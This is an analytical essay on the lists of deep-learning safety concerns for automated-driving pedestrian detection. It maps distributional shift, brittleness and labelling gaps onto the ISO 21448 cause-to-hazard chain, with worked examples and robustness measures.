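# Mixed causes, symptoms and desired properties in lists of deep-learning safety concerns

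## The lists, and the safety terms they borrow

Cars with automated driving functions rely on deep neural networks to find people, vehicles, lanes and signs in camera images. A deep neural network is a long series of simple numerical operations, arranged in layers, with adjustable numbers that an optimisation procedure sets from labelled examples. Engineers don't have to write down what a pedestrian looks like, which nobody could do completely. But the lack of a written description makes safety engineers' work difficult, because their established methods start from a specification and check the product against it.

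Since 2020, engineers in and around the German car industry have published lists of issues that may make a deep-learning component unsafe, such as brittleness, distributional shift or poor labelling. These issues are commonly called "safety concerns", and each list has between four and twenty-four of them. Some are changes in the world, while others are weaknesses of the network, properties it lacks, or limits on what engineers can know about it. Whether this mixture does any harm is a practical question for everyone who has to work from the lists.

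Engineers need these lists mainly for the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is sometimes called an "assurance case" or "safety argumentation". Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) write in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that a manufacturer that wants to release an automated-driving system has to show that it has identified, understood and mitigated every safety-related concern. A mitigation is a measure taken against a concern during development or operation, such as more varied training images or a second sensor. A list lets a team count the concerns and give each one its own branch of the safety case. KI Absicherung ("safeguarding AI"), a publicly funded German project, organised its safety argument around the concerns in this way, as Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues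 (2024) report in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. Its partners wanted a stringent and provable argument for AI modules in highly automated driving, according to *KI Absicherung*, the project page of fortiss, a research institute that took part.

Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the car supplier Bosch, give two further reasons for keeping such a list. First, a mitigation usually has to fit a particular car and task, while a list of problems can be reused across projects. Second, system, data, machine-learning, test and safety engineers all work on the component, so they need a shared account of their concerns.

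An example is a car whose automatic emergency braking depends on a pedestrian detector. For each image from a camera behind the windscreen, the network outputs boxes around the people in it, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Tracking software links the boxes from frame to frame, and the braking function applies the brakes when a tracked person is in the car's path and too close. The manufacturer designed the system for city streets, by day and by night, in dry weather and in rain; these conditions are its operational design domain (ODD). The engineers behind the lists worked on similar systems. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) gives single-frame pedestrian detection from camera and lidar (laser ranging) as the use case of KI Absicherung.

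### Nine concerns, then fourteen

The list of Willers and colleagues, also from Bosch, has nine entries. Applied to the pedestrian detector, they come to this:

1. *Data distribution is not a good approximation of real world.* The images from development may differ from what the camera meets in the street. Some kinds of pedestrian may be too rare in them, or the camera may sit at a slightly different angle in the production car.
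2. *Distributional shift over time.* The street goes on changing after training ends. Willers and colleagues mention new vehicle models with an unfamiliar appearance.
3. *Incomprehensible behaviour.* Nobody can trace how the pixels lead to a box, which hampers methods that reason back from a failure to its causes, such as fault tree analysis.
4. *Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations.* Dangerous scenes can be so rare that test drivers would need an impractical number of hours to meet them by chance.
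5. *Unreliable confidence information.* The score beside a box may be high when the box is wrong.
6. *Brittleness of DNNs.* Noise, bad weather, a rotated object or a patch that an attacker has designed can change the output. (DNN is the usual abbreviation for deep neural network.)
7. *Inadequate separation of test and training data.* Consecutive video frames look alike, so if some go into the training set and others into the test set, the test score comes out too high.
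8. *Dependence on labelling quality.* People usually draw the boxes in the training data by hand, and their mistakes reach both the network and its test results.
9. *Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics.* The standard scores are averages. With the car at 30 km/h, a missed pedestrian 500 metres away counts exactly as much as one directly in front of the bumper.

Two of the four Bosch engineers and two new co-authors circulated a revised list in 2023 and published it in a journal in 2024. It sorts fourteen concerns into four groups by where they originate. The revision keeps six of the nine old entries nearly unchanged, splits the first old entry into four, broadens the other two, and adds two.

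| Origin | Concern in the list of Abrecht and colleagues | Entry of 2020 behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-world context | Highly limited specifiability of the ODD | 1 |
| | Insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD | 1 |
| | Distributional shift over time | 2 |
| Data and data set preparation | Leakage in the development cycle | 7 |
| | Insufficient labelling quality | 8 |
| | Susceptibility to (data) biases | 1 |
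| | Domain mismatch | 1 |
| DNN characteristics | Idiosyncrasies of the model building process | new |
| | Uncertainty quantification challenges | 5 |
| | Brittleness | 6 |
| | Incomprehensibility | 3 |
| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification, and implementation | new |
| | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | 9 |
| | Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | 4 |

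Limited specifiability means that engineers can describe a street scene in words (a junction, wet asphalt, two cyclists) but cannot list the pixel patterns it may produce. Domain mismatch is a difference between development data and field data that comes from how the data was captured or processed, for example with a different camera or with computer-generated pedestrians. The "idiosyncrasies" are side effects of design choices in training. For example, a standard training objective does not penalize confusing a person with the road more than confusing a bus with a truck, although the first error is far worse. Misalignment is the gap between what the developers want, what they manage to specify and what the trained network does. Two networks with equal scores on the training objective can have quite different weaknesses.

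Abrecht and colleagues regard the first and last groups as concerns for any component of an automated-driving system, and only the middle two as specific to deep learning. For example, a detector made of hand-written rules would still face an open world that nobody can specify in full, and its engineers would still have to choose their tests well. The grouping is also meant to show who is best placed to deal with each group of concerns. The paper covers only perception networks that learn from labelled data, in a car whose sensors and intended use stay fixed, which is a narrower scope than its title suggests.

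### Other lists

A month after the first Bosch list, Timo Sämann of the supplier Valeo and two colleagues at Volkswagen, Schlicht and Hüger, published *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), where HAD stands for highly automated driving. It lists five "insufficiencies" of neural networks, each worded as a "lack of" something: generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency. The first two show up when the input changes. Explainability concerns the inside of the network. Plausibility concerns its output, and a detector lacks it if it reports pedestrians at physically impossible positions. Efficiency concerns computing time and memory, which are scarce in a car. Neither Bosch list has an entry named for efficiency, though Abrecht and colleagues treat late predictions as a matter for evaluation, because a box that arrives too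 late is as useless as a missing one.

A third list from the same year has four entries: black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic and instability. Schwalbe and colleagues (2020), in *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception*, used them as the starting point for safety requirements, with a pedestrian detector as the example.

These groups knew each other's work. Peter Schlicht, one of Sämann's co-authors, reviewed the paper of Willers and colleagues, and Schwalbe's group thanked both him and Willers. The groups were in regular contact and worked on the same sort of component, so isolation does not explain why they divided the problem differently, into nine, five and four entries. Abrecht and colleagues later remarked that the five insufficiencies of Sämann and colleagues are missing properties, whereas their own list covers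 the sources of insufficiencies.

The longest list comes from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich. In *AI Hazard Management*, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) collected 24 "AI hazards" from the literature and classified each by the stage of development or operation at which it appears, its mode (technical, socio-technical or procedural) and whether it belongs to the AI software or to the wider application. The list includes familiar entries such as incorrect labels, lack of robustness and data drift, but also project-management problems such as insufficient documentation and missing hardware requirements. It covers applications beyond cars, and the case study is a network that detects faults in a power grid. But they too use pedestrian detection as an illustration. They note that standard detectors find light-skinned pedestrians more reliably than dark-skinned ones,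 and that the cause may lie in the data, the training objective or the choice of evaluation metric.

### The chain in ISO 21448

The Bosch engineers tied their lists to ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization that is also known as SOTIF. It covers cases where a car is dangerous even though nothing is broken, such as when a pedestrian detector misses a person despite perfect hardware and flawless code. The text mentions machine learning as a field where such cases matter in particular. An older series, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems and assumes that the function as intended is safe.

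The chain begins with a functional insufficiency, of which ISO (2022) recognises two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the requirements. For example, if the requirements don't say that the car must brake for people on electric scooters, the detector may never have learned to find them. A performance insufficiency is a limit on technical capability, such as a detector finding people in dark clothing much less often at dusk than at noon. The limit exists even while the car is parked in a garage. However, a limit counts as a functional insufficiency only if it can contribute to hazardous behaviour of the car or to a failure to cope with foreseeable misuse. Until someone has established this, ISO calls it a "potential functional insufficiency".

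The next link, the triggering condition, lies outside the network. It is a specific condition in a scenario that activates the insufficiency, here a man in a dark coat who steps off the kerb at dusk. Several conditions can also build up gradually, as when the light fades and it starts to rain, until the detector begins to miss him.

The network then outputs no box for the man. ISO calls this an output insufficiency, the result when a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in one element of the system. Willers and colleagues point out that one missing box in one frame may not matter, because tracking software can bridge the gap, but a full second of missing boxes is more serious. Engineers can also learn little about the cause from the missing box itself. Abrecht and colleagues stress that very different triggering conditions can produce the same output insufficiency and may need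 different remedies, so engineers cannot treat missed pedestrians as a single problem.

The last step is hazardous behaviour by the whole car, which drives on without braking. Whether the chain reaches this step depends on the rest of the system. If a radar also detects the man and the braking function accepts the radar signal alone, the car brakes despite the output insufficiency. ISO calls a functional insufficiency single-point if it leads directly to hazardous behaviour, and multiple-point if it does so only together with insufficiencies in other elements.

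The chain also applies to the opposite mistake. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes hard unnecessarily. A similar mistake in the city would be braking for a life-size poster of a pedestrian at a bus stop.

A hazard, in this vocabulary, is a "potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level". ISO took the wording from ISO 26262 and replaced "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so a hazard can arise in a car that works exactly as built. In the example, the hazard is the car's unbraked approach to a person. Harm follows only if the man is in the path and neither he nor the driver averts the collision in time. The missing box is therefore not a hazard, and neither is the weakness at dusk. Schnitzer and colleagues define "AI hazards" as the underlying causes of an AI system's inability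 to keep up its intended function, so these are not hazards in this sense either, but lie at the opposite end of the chain from the collision.

Abrecht and colleagues' diagram places safety concerns directly before the functional insufficiency, as its source. Their example is a road sign that requires a stop but has no counterpart in the training data. The concern is the gap in the training data, the triggering condition is the appearance of the sign, and the output insufficiency is a wrong reading of it. If the network happens to mistake the sign for another that also requires a stop, the car stops and nothing hazardous happens.

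ISO has since extended the scheme further into machine learning. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) proposes a causal model for the sources of functional insufficiencies in AI systems, with its own classes of root causes. It leaves hazard analysis to the standards for the whole vehicle. Abrecht and colleagues count it among the standards inspired by the idea of safety concerns. A further part, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, is in preparation and will cover only definitions and concepts, and the vocabulary is not yet settled.

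### Fault, error and failure

Safety and reliability engineers had their own chain, from fault to error to failure, long before this. Algirdas Avizienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr gave it its standard form in a 2004 taxonomy of dependable computing. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the service the system delivers departs from correct service. Suppose a programmer mixed up metres and feet in a car's braking function. The mix-up is the fault, and it can lie dormant for years. When the software runs that line with a pedestrian ahead, it stores a wrong distance in memory, which is the error. The car then brakes late, which is the failure. The chain can repeat, since the failure of a part acts as a fault in the larger system that contains it.

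The two chains are partly parallel. A functional insufficiency resembles a dormant fault, and a triggering condition resembles whatever activates it. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, but holds that they need measures of their own. The example shows why. A programmer can find the mix-up of units in one line and correct it. The detector's weakness at dusk is spread over all the network's weights, no line of code is wrong, and the team may not have promised any particular performance at dusk.

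The word "error" is ambiguous here. In the chain used by Sämann and colleagues, an insufficiency is a latent, systematic weakness, an error is a measurable malfunction of the network, meaning a wrong output, and a failure is a malfunction of the whole driving system, such as needless braking. In the 2004 scheme, a wrong output from the detector would already be a failure of the detector, and "error" would refer to something inside it. Willers and colleagues also use "error" for the wrong output. They write "triggering event" where ISO now has "triggering condition" because they worked from the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448. The terms of the 2022 standard avoid the ambiguity, with "output insufficiency" for the detector's missing box and "hazardous behaviour" for the car's failure to brake.

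### Four entries that do not line up

Willers and colleagues list distributional shift, incomprehensible behaviour, unreliable confidence and brittleness as entries 2, 3, 5 and 6. The four have the same rank and format, and a team working down the list will ask the same questions of each. Yet they are hard to place at the same point in the chain.

Brittleness is a lasting trait of the trained network, which makes it look like a functional insufficiency. Sämann and colleagues classify the lack of robustness that way, while Abrecht and colleagues place brittleness one link earlier, as the source of an insufficiency. Distributional shift happens in the street, where electric scooters appear and fashions change while the network's weights stay the same, so it seems to belong with the triggering conditions at least as much as with the sources. Unreliable confidence is a bad score attached to a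 detection box, and Sämann and colleagues give it as an example of an error, which puts it at the output. Incomprehensible behaviour has no obvious place in the chain. Even if the engineers had a complete explanation of the detector, it would still output no box for the man in the dark coat.

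## Causes: distributional shift and gaps in the data

Engineers can use the intervention test to find out whether a listed concern is a cause. They change it, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the trained network changes or fails more or less often in use. Adding night images to the training set and retraining produces a network with different weights, so a lack of night images is a cause. Incomprehensible behaviour fails the test because explaining it does not by itself change the weights.

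*Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (George, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that can serve as such a test, although the study's purpose was to make artificial night images for training. The experiment used EuroCity Persons, a collection of 47,300 street images from 31 European cities. Pedestron, a detector trained only on daytime images, had a miss rate of 14% by day and 20% by night. (These are log-average miss rates, which average over nine sensitivity settings, from one false box per hundred images to one per image.) After further training on 4,000 real night images, its miss rate at night fell to 14%. A YOLO detector, which has a different architecture, had a miss rate of 15% by day and 19% by night, and the same further training lowered its night rate to 16%.

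More training of any kind might have helped a little, so it matters what was in the images. The team also trained Pedestron on artificial night images from InstructPix2Pix, a general image-editing model, and reused the boxes from the daytime originals. The miss rate at night rose from 20% to 37%. The editing had distorted some of the scenes, which can spoil the match between the people and the old boxes. Bad training data therefore also passes the intervention test, since adding it raised the miss rate.

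The lack of night images explains only part of Pedestron's higher miss rate at night. On an easier part of the test set, which leaves out very small and heavily hidden people, its miss rate was 4% by day and 11% at night. Training on the 4,000 real night images lowered the night rate to 7%. Perhaps the gap remains because dark images contain less information, or because 4,000 images were too few.

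Suppose the detector misses the man in the dark coat at dusk. If the engineers add dusk images and retrain, the weights change, and so does the detector's behaviour in every dark street. If the man walks under a street lamp instead, the weights stay the same and the detector finds him in this one scene. If more pedestrians are out in the dark in winter, the weights also stay the same and the detector performs as before in each kind of scene, but it misses more people per thousand because dark scenes are more common.

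The missing dusk images caused the network's weakness. The dusk and the coat are the triggering condition that exposes it, and the longer nights are a distributional shift that changes how often this happens. Unlike a triggering condition, which belongs to a particular scene, a shift cannot be seen in a single image. Abrecht and colleagues, however, list both missing data and shift over time as sources of a functional insufficiency.

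Labelling quality only partly passes the test for a cause. Suppose the people who draw the boxes regularly overlook pedestrians behind parked cars. Correcting the boxes in the training set and retraining produces a different network, so these mistakes are a cause. Correcting the same mistakes in the test set changes the score, but not the network or its behaviour in the street. A factor can also pass the test without being harmful. Abrecht and colleagues mention that a small amount of label noise in training can even help a network generalise.

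### Shift over time, domain mismatch and coverage

For a formal definition, let *x* be a camera image and *y* the boxes that a perfect annotator would draw on it. A probability distribution over pairs (*x*, *y*) describes which images occur and how often. Let *P* be the distribution behind the development data, *Q*₀ the one the car meets on the day of its release, and *Q*₁ the one it meets a year later. A distributional shift is a difference between two of these distributions. If R(*Q*) is the miss rate of a network with fixed weights under distribution *Q*, its total loss after a year splits into two parts:

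R(*Q*₁) − R(*P*) = [R(*Q*₀) − R(*P*)] + [R(*Q*₁) − R(*Q*₀)]

The first bracket is the loss on the day of release, and domain mismatch contributes to it. The second is the loss after release, caused by shift over time. Engineers can reduce domain mismatch before release, for example by recording with the production camera, but they cannot record images from *Q*₁ because it doesn't exist yet. Willers and colleagues note that the input distribution would keep changing even if someone trained a "perfect" algorithm.

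Abrecht and colleagues name the seasons, ageing sensors, fashion and new technology as sources of shift over time. An ageing lens and a lens from another supplier may blur the image in the same way, but the first counts as shift over time and the second as domain mismatch, because the division depends more on timing than on physics. Abrecht and colleagues also separate the distribution of conditions in the ODD, which people describe in words such as "rain" or "cyclist", from the distribution of sensor data, such as pixels. A new lens changes only the distribution of sensor data, while longer nights change both distributions.

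Insufficient coverage also belongs in the first bracket. A team can collect only a finite sample of an endlessly varied world, so even data recorded with the right camera in the right cities may get the proportions wrong or miss some things altogether. Abrecht and colleagues also count missing or under-represented objects, for instance from another region, as domain mismatch, so a team that forgot to record in Scandinavia could list the problem under either entry.

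Most of these examples concern *x*, the images. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the correct answer for any given input the same. The correct answer can also change, for example when a manufacturer decides that people on electric scooters need their own class and old images of them need new labels. Collecting more images would not fix the outdated labels. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a method for splitting a drop in performance into a part from changed inputs and a part from a changed relation between inputs and labels.

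### More night, same network

Suppose the detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 10% by night. In summer, 10% of the pedestrians the car meets are out at night, so the average miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. In winter, 30% are out at night, and the average rises to 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%. Out of 10,000 pedestrians, the detector misses 280 in summer and 440 in winter, though the network is the same.

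The 1.6-point increase is the change in the night share (0.2) times the gap between the two miss rates (8 points). Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, prove this relationship for any fixed predictor and two groups. The paper is about tabular data, but the proof doesn't depend on the kind of data. With more than two groups, the change in the average is at most the gap between the best and worst groups times the size of the shift, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes in the groups' shares. Both results hold only under subpopulation shift, where the groups' proportions change but the data within each group keeps the same distribution.

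The average miss rate rises only because both factors are present. If the detector missed 10% by day as well, winter would not change the average. If engineers reduced the night rate to 4%, winter would raise the average only from 2.2% to 2.6%. In spring the shift reverses and the average falls. The 1.6-point rise can't be divided into a part due to the weakness and a part due to the winter, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a part due to its width and a part due to its height.

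Several shifts can also happen together, since winter brings rain as well as darkness. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, extend the intervention test to this situation. They compute how the model would perform under every combination of changed and unchanged distributions. They then assign each shift its average contribution over all the orders in which the shifts could be added, a rule from game theory known as the Shapley value. Suppose longer nights alone add 1.6 points, more rain alone adds 0.5, and both together add 2.7, because wet streets in the dark are especially hard. Night contributes 1.6 points if it is added first and 2.2 if it is added after rain, so its share is the average, 1.9. Rain gets the remaining 0.8.

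Nobody has observed a winter with longer nights and no extra rain, so Zhang and colleagues estimate such cases by reweighting the old data. In the example, each summer night image would count three times, because the night share has tripled. The method works only if everything in the new environment also occurs at least sometimes in the old one. For example, it cannot account for electric scooters if the old data contain none.

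### Measured losses

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured such gaps between conditions in real detectors. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large driving data set, and tested them without further training on images of fog, rain, snow and night from another data set, ACDC. They scored the detectors by mAP50, which runs from 0 to 1, rewards finding objects and penalises false boxes, and averaged it over cars, buses, trucks and persons. The table gives the relative loss in this average against clear daytime images from BDD100K.

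| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Night, persons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% | 42% |
| YOLOv8m | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% | 35% |
| YOLO11m | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% | 35% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% | 37% |
| DETR | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% | 49% |

The average over the four classes can mislead because each class makes up a quarter of the score, however few examples it has. The night images contain 2,000 cars and 829 persons but only 57 buses and 22 trucks. The detectors lost between 73% and 91% of their score on trucks, so those 22 trucks strongly affect the night column. The figures for persons are more reliable. The zeros for fog are also misleading. Every detector lost between 9% and 13% on persons in fog, but the average hides this loss, partly because the detectors did better on the 23 buses in the fog images than on buses in clear weather.

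Mahin and colleagues write that their design isolates the effect of the environment. I doubt it does, since ACDC comes from other roads and cameras, and they did not test the detectors on its clear daytime images.

The losses in the table therefore reflect both the weather and a domain mismatch. George and colleagues used a single data set, which may partly explain why their night-time loss looks milder, although the two measures are not directly comparable. Darkness alone can still cause a large loss. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a sharp drop in performance for a detector trained on daytime images from BDD100K and tested on night-time ones. None of these daytime detectors was trained on night images, so a production detector trained with some night data should lose less.

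### Does shift expose a weakness or create one?

Both Bosch lists and Burton (2022), *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, include shift among the sources of functional insufficiencies. The day and night example is an argument against this. The miss rate at night was already 10% in summer, and a test on night images in July would have revealed it. Winter only meant that the detector encountered more people in the dark, where it is weak. On this view, shift belongs with the triggering conditions, because it is a change in how common they are.

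The opposing argument is that something can be insufficient only for a particular purpose. A bridge built for ten-tonne lorries becomes too weak when the lorries weigh twenty tonnes, even though the bridge hasn't changed. ISO's definition of a functional insufficiency requires that the limit can contribute to a hazard, so a detector that cannot recognise a kangaroo has no functional insufficiency if its ODD is the city of Stuttgart. If the streets change so that an existing limit can contribute to a hazard, the car gains a functional insufficiency.

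The unseen stop sign of Abrecht and colleagues supports the view that shift only exposes weaknesses. The sign is new to the network but within the scope of the system, and it may have stood at its junction for years before anyone recorded the training data. Retraining with pictures of the sign changes the network, but taking the sign down changes only what happens at that junction. The error does not require a shift, because *Q*₀ and *Q*₁ both contain the sign. Engineers could have found the error before release by testing the network on photographs of the sign. If more towns put up the same sign later, the car will meet it more often, but the gap in the data has existed since the network was trained.

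Electric scooters are harder to fit into that view. According to Abrecht and colleagues, their arrival was unforeseen, many detection data sets lack them, and a detector would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian. If engineers trained a network before scooters existed, no test team could have photographed one, and the requirements had no gap at the time. The network's weights were always such that it would mistake a rider for a pedestrian, but if that counts as an existing weakness, every network already has a weakness for every vehicle that anyone will ever invent, and engineers can't do anything with a list like that. ISO's condition was not met either, because the limit could not contribute to a hazard until riders were crossing the street at 20 km/h while the car predicted that they would move at walking pace.

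The two sides mean different things by "weakness". Distributional shift changes what a network encounters on the street, but not how it responds to a given image. Shift therefore never creates a standing weakness, which is a lasting tendency to err on certain inputs. But it can quickly turn a harmless weakness into a functional insufficiency, because whether the network's responses are good enough depends on what it encounters.

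For engineers, it matters more whether a test at the time of release could have found the problem. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) separates attributes that are rare in the training data from those that are completely absent, and treats the absent ones as harder to deal with. The sign and the scooter are both absent from the training data, but only the scooter did not yet exist. In the day and night example, the average miss rate can never exceed 10%, however long the nights get. For scooter riders, no such limit is known until someone measures how often the detector misses them. Treating shift as a source of insufficiencies therefore makes sense for scooters but is misleading for winter nights.

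### Where to stop asking why

The detector missed the man in the dark coat because it is weak at dusk. The training set has few dusk images, perhaps because the recording drivers worked from nine to five, since night shifts cost more. Each of these causes passes the intervention test, since even paying for night shifts would eventually lead to a better detector, so engineers cannot use the test alone to decide how far back to trace the causes.

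A useful rule is not to count the consequences of a change as further causes. When the share of night scenes rises, headlights become more common, children become rarer and coats look darker. A team that examined each variable separately would find that all four had changed, and might report four causes instead of one. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by examining each variable conditional on the variables that influence it. Headlights are as common at night as before, so only the share of night scenes has changed.

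Doing this requires knowing what influences what, which cannot be learned from performance figures alone. Zhang and colleagues give a small example, a model that predicts *y* as φ times *x*. In one case, *y* causes *x*, and the average of *y* moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other, *x* causes *y*, and the average of *x* moves by the same amount. The model's mean squared error changes by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both cases.

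When tracing a failure back to earlier causes, a sensible place to stop is a step that the organisation can change and whose change would prevent more than that one failure. If the engineers stop at the missing images, they will add pictures of men in dark coats at dusk. If they go back to the recording schedule, they will also get images from early mornings and late evenings, even though nobody has complained about those times yet. If they go back to the budget, the remedy has little to do with pedestrian detection. A data engineer and a project manager may reasonably stop at different points.

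The search stops at the longer nights, because engineers cannot shorten them. The manufacturer can only lower the 10% miss rate at night or remove night driving from the operational design domain (ODD). Removing night driving would reduce the night share to zero and the average miss rate to 2%.

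## Symptoms and standing weaknesses: brittleness

To lower the detector's miss rate at night, engineers first have to find out what is wrong with it, usually from its outputs alone. *Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras* (2018), which compared YOLO's counts with human counts, gives two examples of how odd these outputs can look. While one person was in view of a fixed camera at a street café for about twelve seconds, YOLO sometimes detected nobody, sometimes one person and sometimes two. In a New York alley with two cars, it occasionally detected only one.

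Engineers use the term flicker for detection boxes that come and go while the scene stays much the same. Flicker is a symptom, an observable pattern in the outputs that shows a weakness. The weakness behind it may be brittleness, a lasting tendency of the network to react strongly to changes that should not matter. Abrecht and colleagues likewise call unstable predictions over consecutive video frames a manifestation of brittleness.

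Engineers can remove a symptom of brittleness without fixing the underlying weakness. *Albireo* (2026) describes a system for detecting objects in video on small computers. When the detector misses a known object in one frame, the tracking software keeps the object if its last real detection had a confidence of at least 0.5 and the software has not already done this for too many frames in a row. The output looks steadier, but the detector's weights have not changed. When the developers let the software bridge five or eight frames, accuracy fell because boxes stayed on the screen after the detector had stopped supporting them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) goes further with traffic signs. Once the software has locked a label for a sign, it keeps reporting that label until enough contrary evidence builds up. A team that looked only at the final output could easily conclude that the classifier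 had become reliable.

A detector can also be brittle without showing the symptom of unstable output. If it misses a man in a dark coat in every frame, its output is steady.

### From flicker to weakness

Some flicker is harmless or even correct. If a passing van hides the man for three frames, his box should disappear. Motion blur, oncoming headlights and camera movement also change the image from frame to frame. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measured the effect of camera movement in drone footage, where a network assigns a label such as "road" to each pixel. Between consecutive frames, 30.25% of the labels changed at the same position in the image. Correcting for the drone's movement reduced this to 26.24%, so the movement explained about an eighth of the flicker.

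In *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022) tried to eliminate the harmless explanations one at a time. They pointed a surveillance camera at a motionless scene of model cars and people and counted how many objects YOLOv5 found in each frame. The count still varied between neighbouring frames by up to 17.4% of the true number. Without video compression the largest variation fell to 13.0%, and with a lamp that did not flicker it fell to 8.7%. The network gives the same answer whenever it processes the same frame, so the rest had to come from differences between the frames. Paul and colleagues traced it to the camera, which keeps adjusting its exposure and amplification to make the video pleasant to watch, in ways that people can hardly see.

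They call the camera's adjustments the root cause. In the terms of ISO 21448, however, an adjustment is a triggering condition, and the weakness is the network's strong reaction to it. Retraining results support this reading. After retraining, YOLOv5 flickered less and software that relied on it made about 40% fewer object-tracking mistakes, even though the cameras kept adjusting.

Flicker is also a useful warning because it can be detected without hand-drawn boxes. *Failing to Learn* (2017) describes a system that looks for disagreements between successive frames, or between two side-by-side cameras, to find objects a self-driving car has missed. According to *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024), instability is common even in detectors with excellent accuracy, since metrics such as mean average precision usually ignore the order of the frames, so they miss flicker.

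### What counts as brittle, and how to measure it

A network is brittle if changing its input without changing the meaning of the scene can cause a large change in its output. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a monkey. When researchers pasted a guitar over part of it, a detector reported a person. The change can be large and visible, as long as a human would still describe the relevant object in the same way. Adding light fog to an image therefore tests for brittleness, but adding fog so thick that nobody could see the object does not.

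Abrecht and colleagues also include changes in illumination under brittleness, so the term covers the detector's weakness at dusk. The man the detector missed can then appear twice in a safety case, once under the gap in the training data that caused the weakness and once under brittleness, the weakness itself.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) helped distinguish several ways engineers measure brittleness. In the table, *f* is the network, *x* is an image and *y* is the correct answer.

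| Measure | Change to the image | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption robustness | Noise, blur, weather or poor image quality, *c* | Average over *c* of Pr[*f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y*] |
| Perturbation robustness | A slight everyday change, ε | Average over ε of Pr[*f*(ε(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)] |
| Adversarial robustness | A change δ, up to size *b*, that an attacker designs | Pr[*f*(*x* + δ) = *y* for every allowed δ] |

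Tests of perturbation robustness measure flicker under controlled conditions. They compare a network's predictions with each other, not with the correct answer, so a network that gives the same wrong answer for every frame gets a perfect score. Hendrycks and Dietterich use short sequences in which, for example, an image slides sideways one pixel at a time, and count how often the predicted class changes from one frame to the next.

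To measure corruption robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity, to the test images of ImageNet, a large photo collection. Some kinds of damage cause more errors than others, so they divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early network. On this scale, where lower is better, AlexNet scores 100 and the newer ResNet-50 scores 76.7. But ResNet-50 also made fewer errors on clean images, 23.9% against 43.5%. When they counted only the errors that the damage added, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

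Measured brittleness depends heavily on whether the measure is an average or a worst case. Suppose the pedestrian detector finds the person in 95 of 100 clean images, and in 88 on average after ordinary noise, blur and rain. An attacker who designs a separate pattern for each image might bring the number down to 5. Both 88 and 5 measure the brittleness of the same network, so a safety case that reports only one is incomplete.

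These measures also need some adaptation for use in cars. ImageNet networks give one label per image, but a detector outputs many boxes, so applying the measures to it requires matching boxes from one frame to the next.

### One entry at several levels

Willers and colleagues define a safety concern as an underlying issue that either directly causes a functional insufficiency or is a black-box characteristic that makes safety hard to assess. They list brittleness as a safety concern, so by this definition it underlies the insufficiency.

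Abrecht and colleagues keep brittleness there and illustrate it with an attack. A car approaches a stop sign at a junction where somebody has placed an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead the network. The detector misses the sign, and the car may not stop. The patch is the triggering condition, the missed sign is the output insufficiency, and driving on is the hazardous behaviour. Brittleness is the source of a functional insufficiency that lets the patch cause the error. Willers and colleagues are especially worried about patches because the attacker only has to change the street, not break into the car's computer.

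In this example, Abrecht and colleagues call brittleness the source of a functional insufficiency, so the two should be different things. But they describe the insufficiency only as an adversarial input leading to a wrong prediction, which is already part of what brittleness means.

Burton puts the same weakness one step later in the causal chain. In his table for a pedestrian detector, the row on missed people lists "lack of robustness" as the insufficiency and gives it a separate cause. But that cause concerns the way DNNs respond to minor changes in their inputs, which is hard to distinguish from a lack of robustness. The row on false alarms is more informative because the cause is spurious correlations in the training data, which engineers can look for in the images before training.

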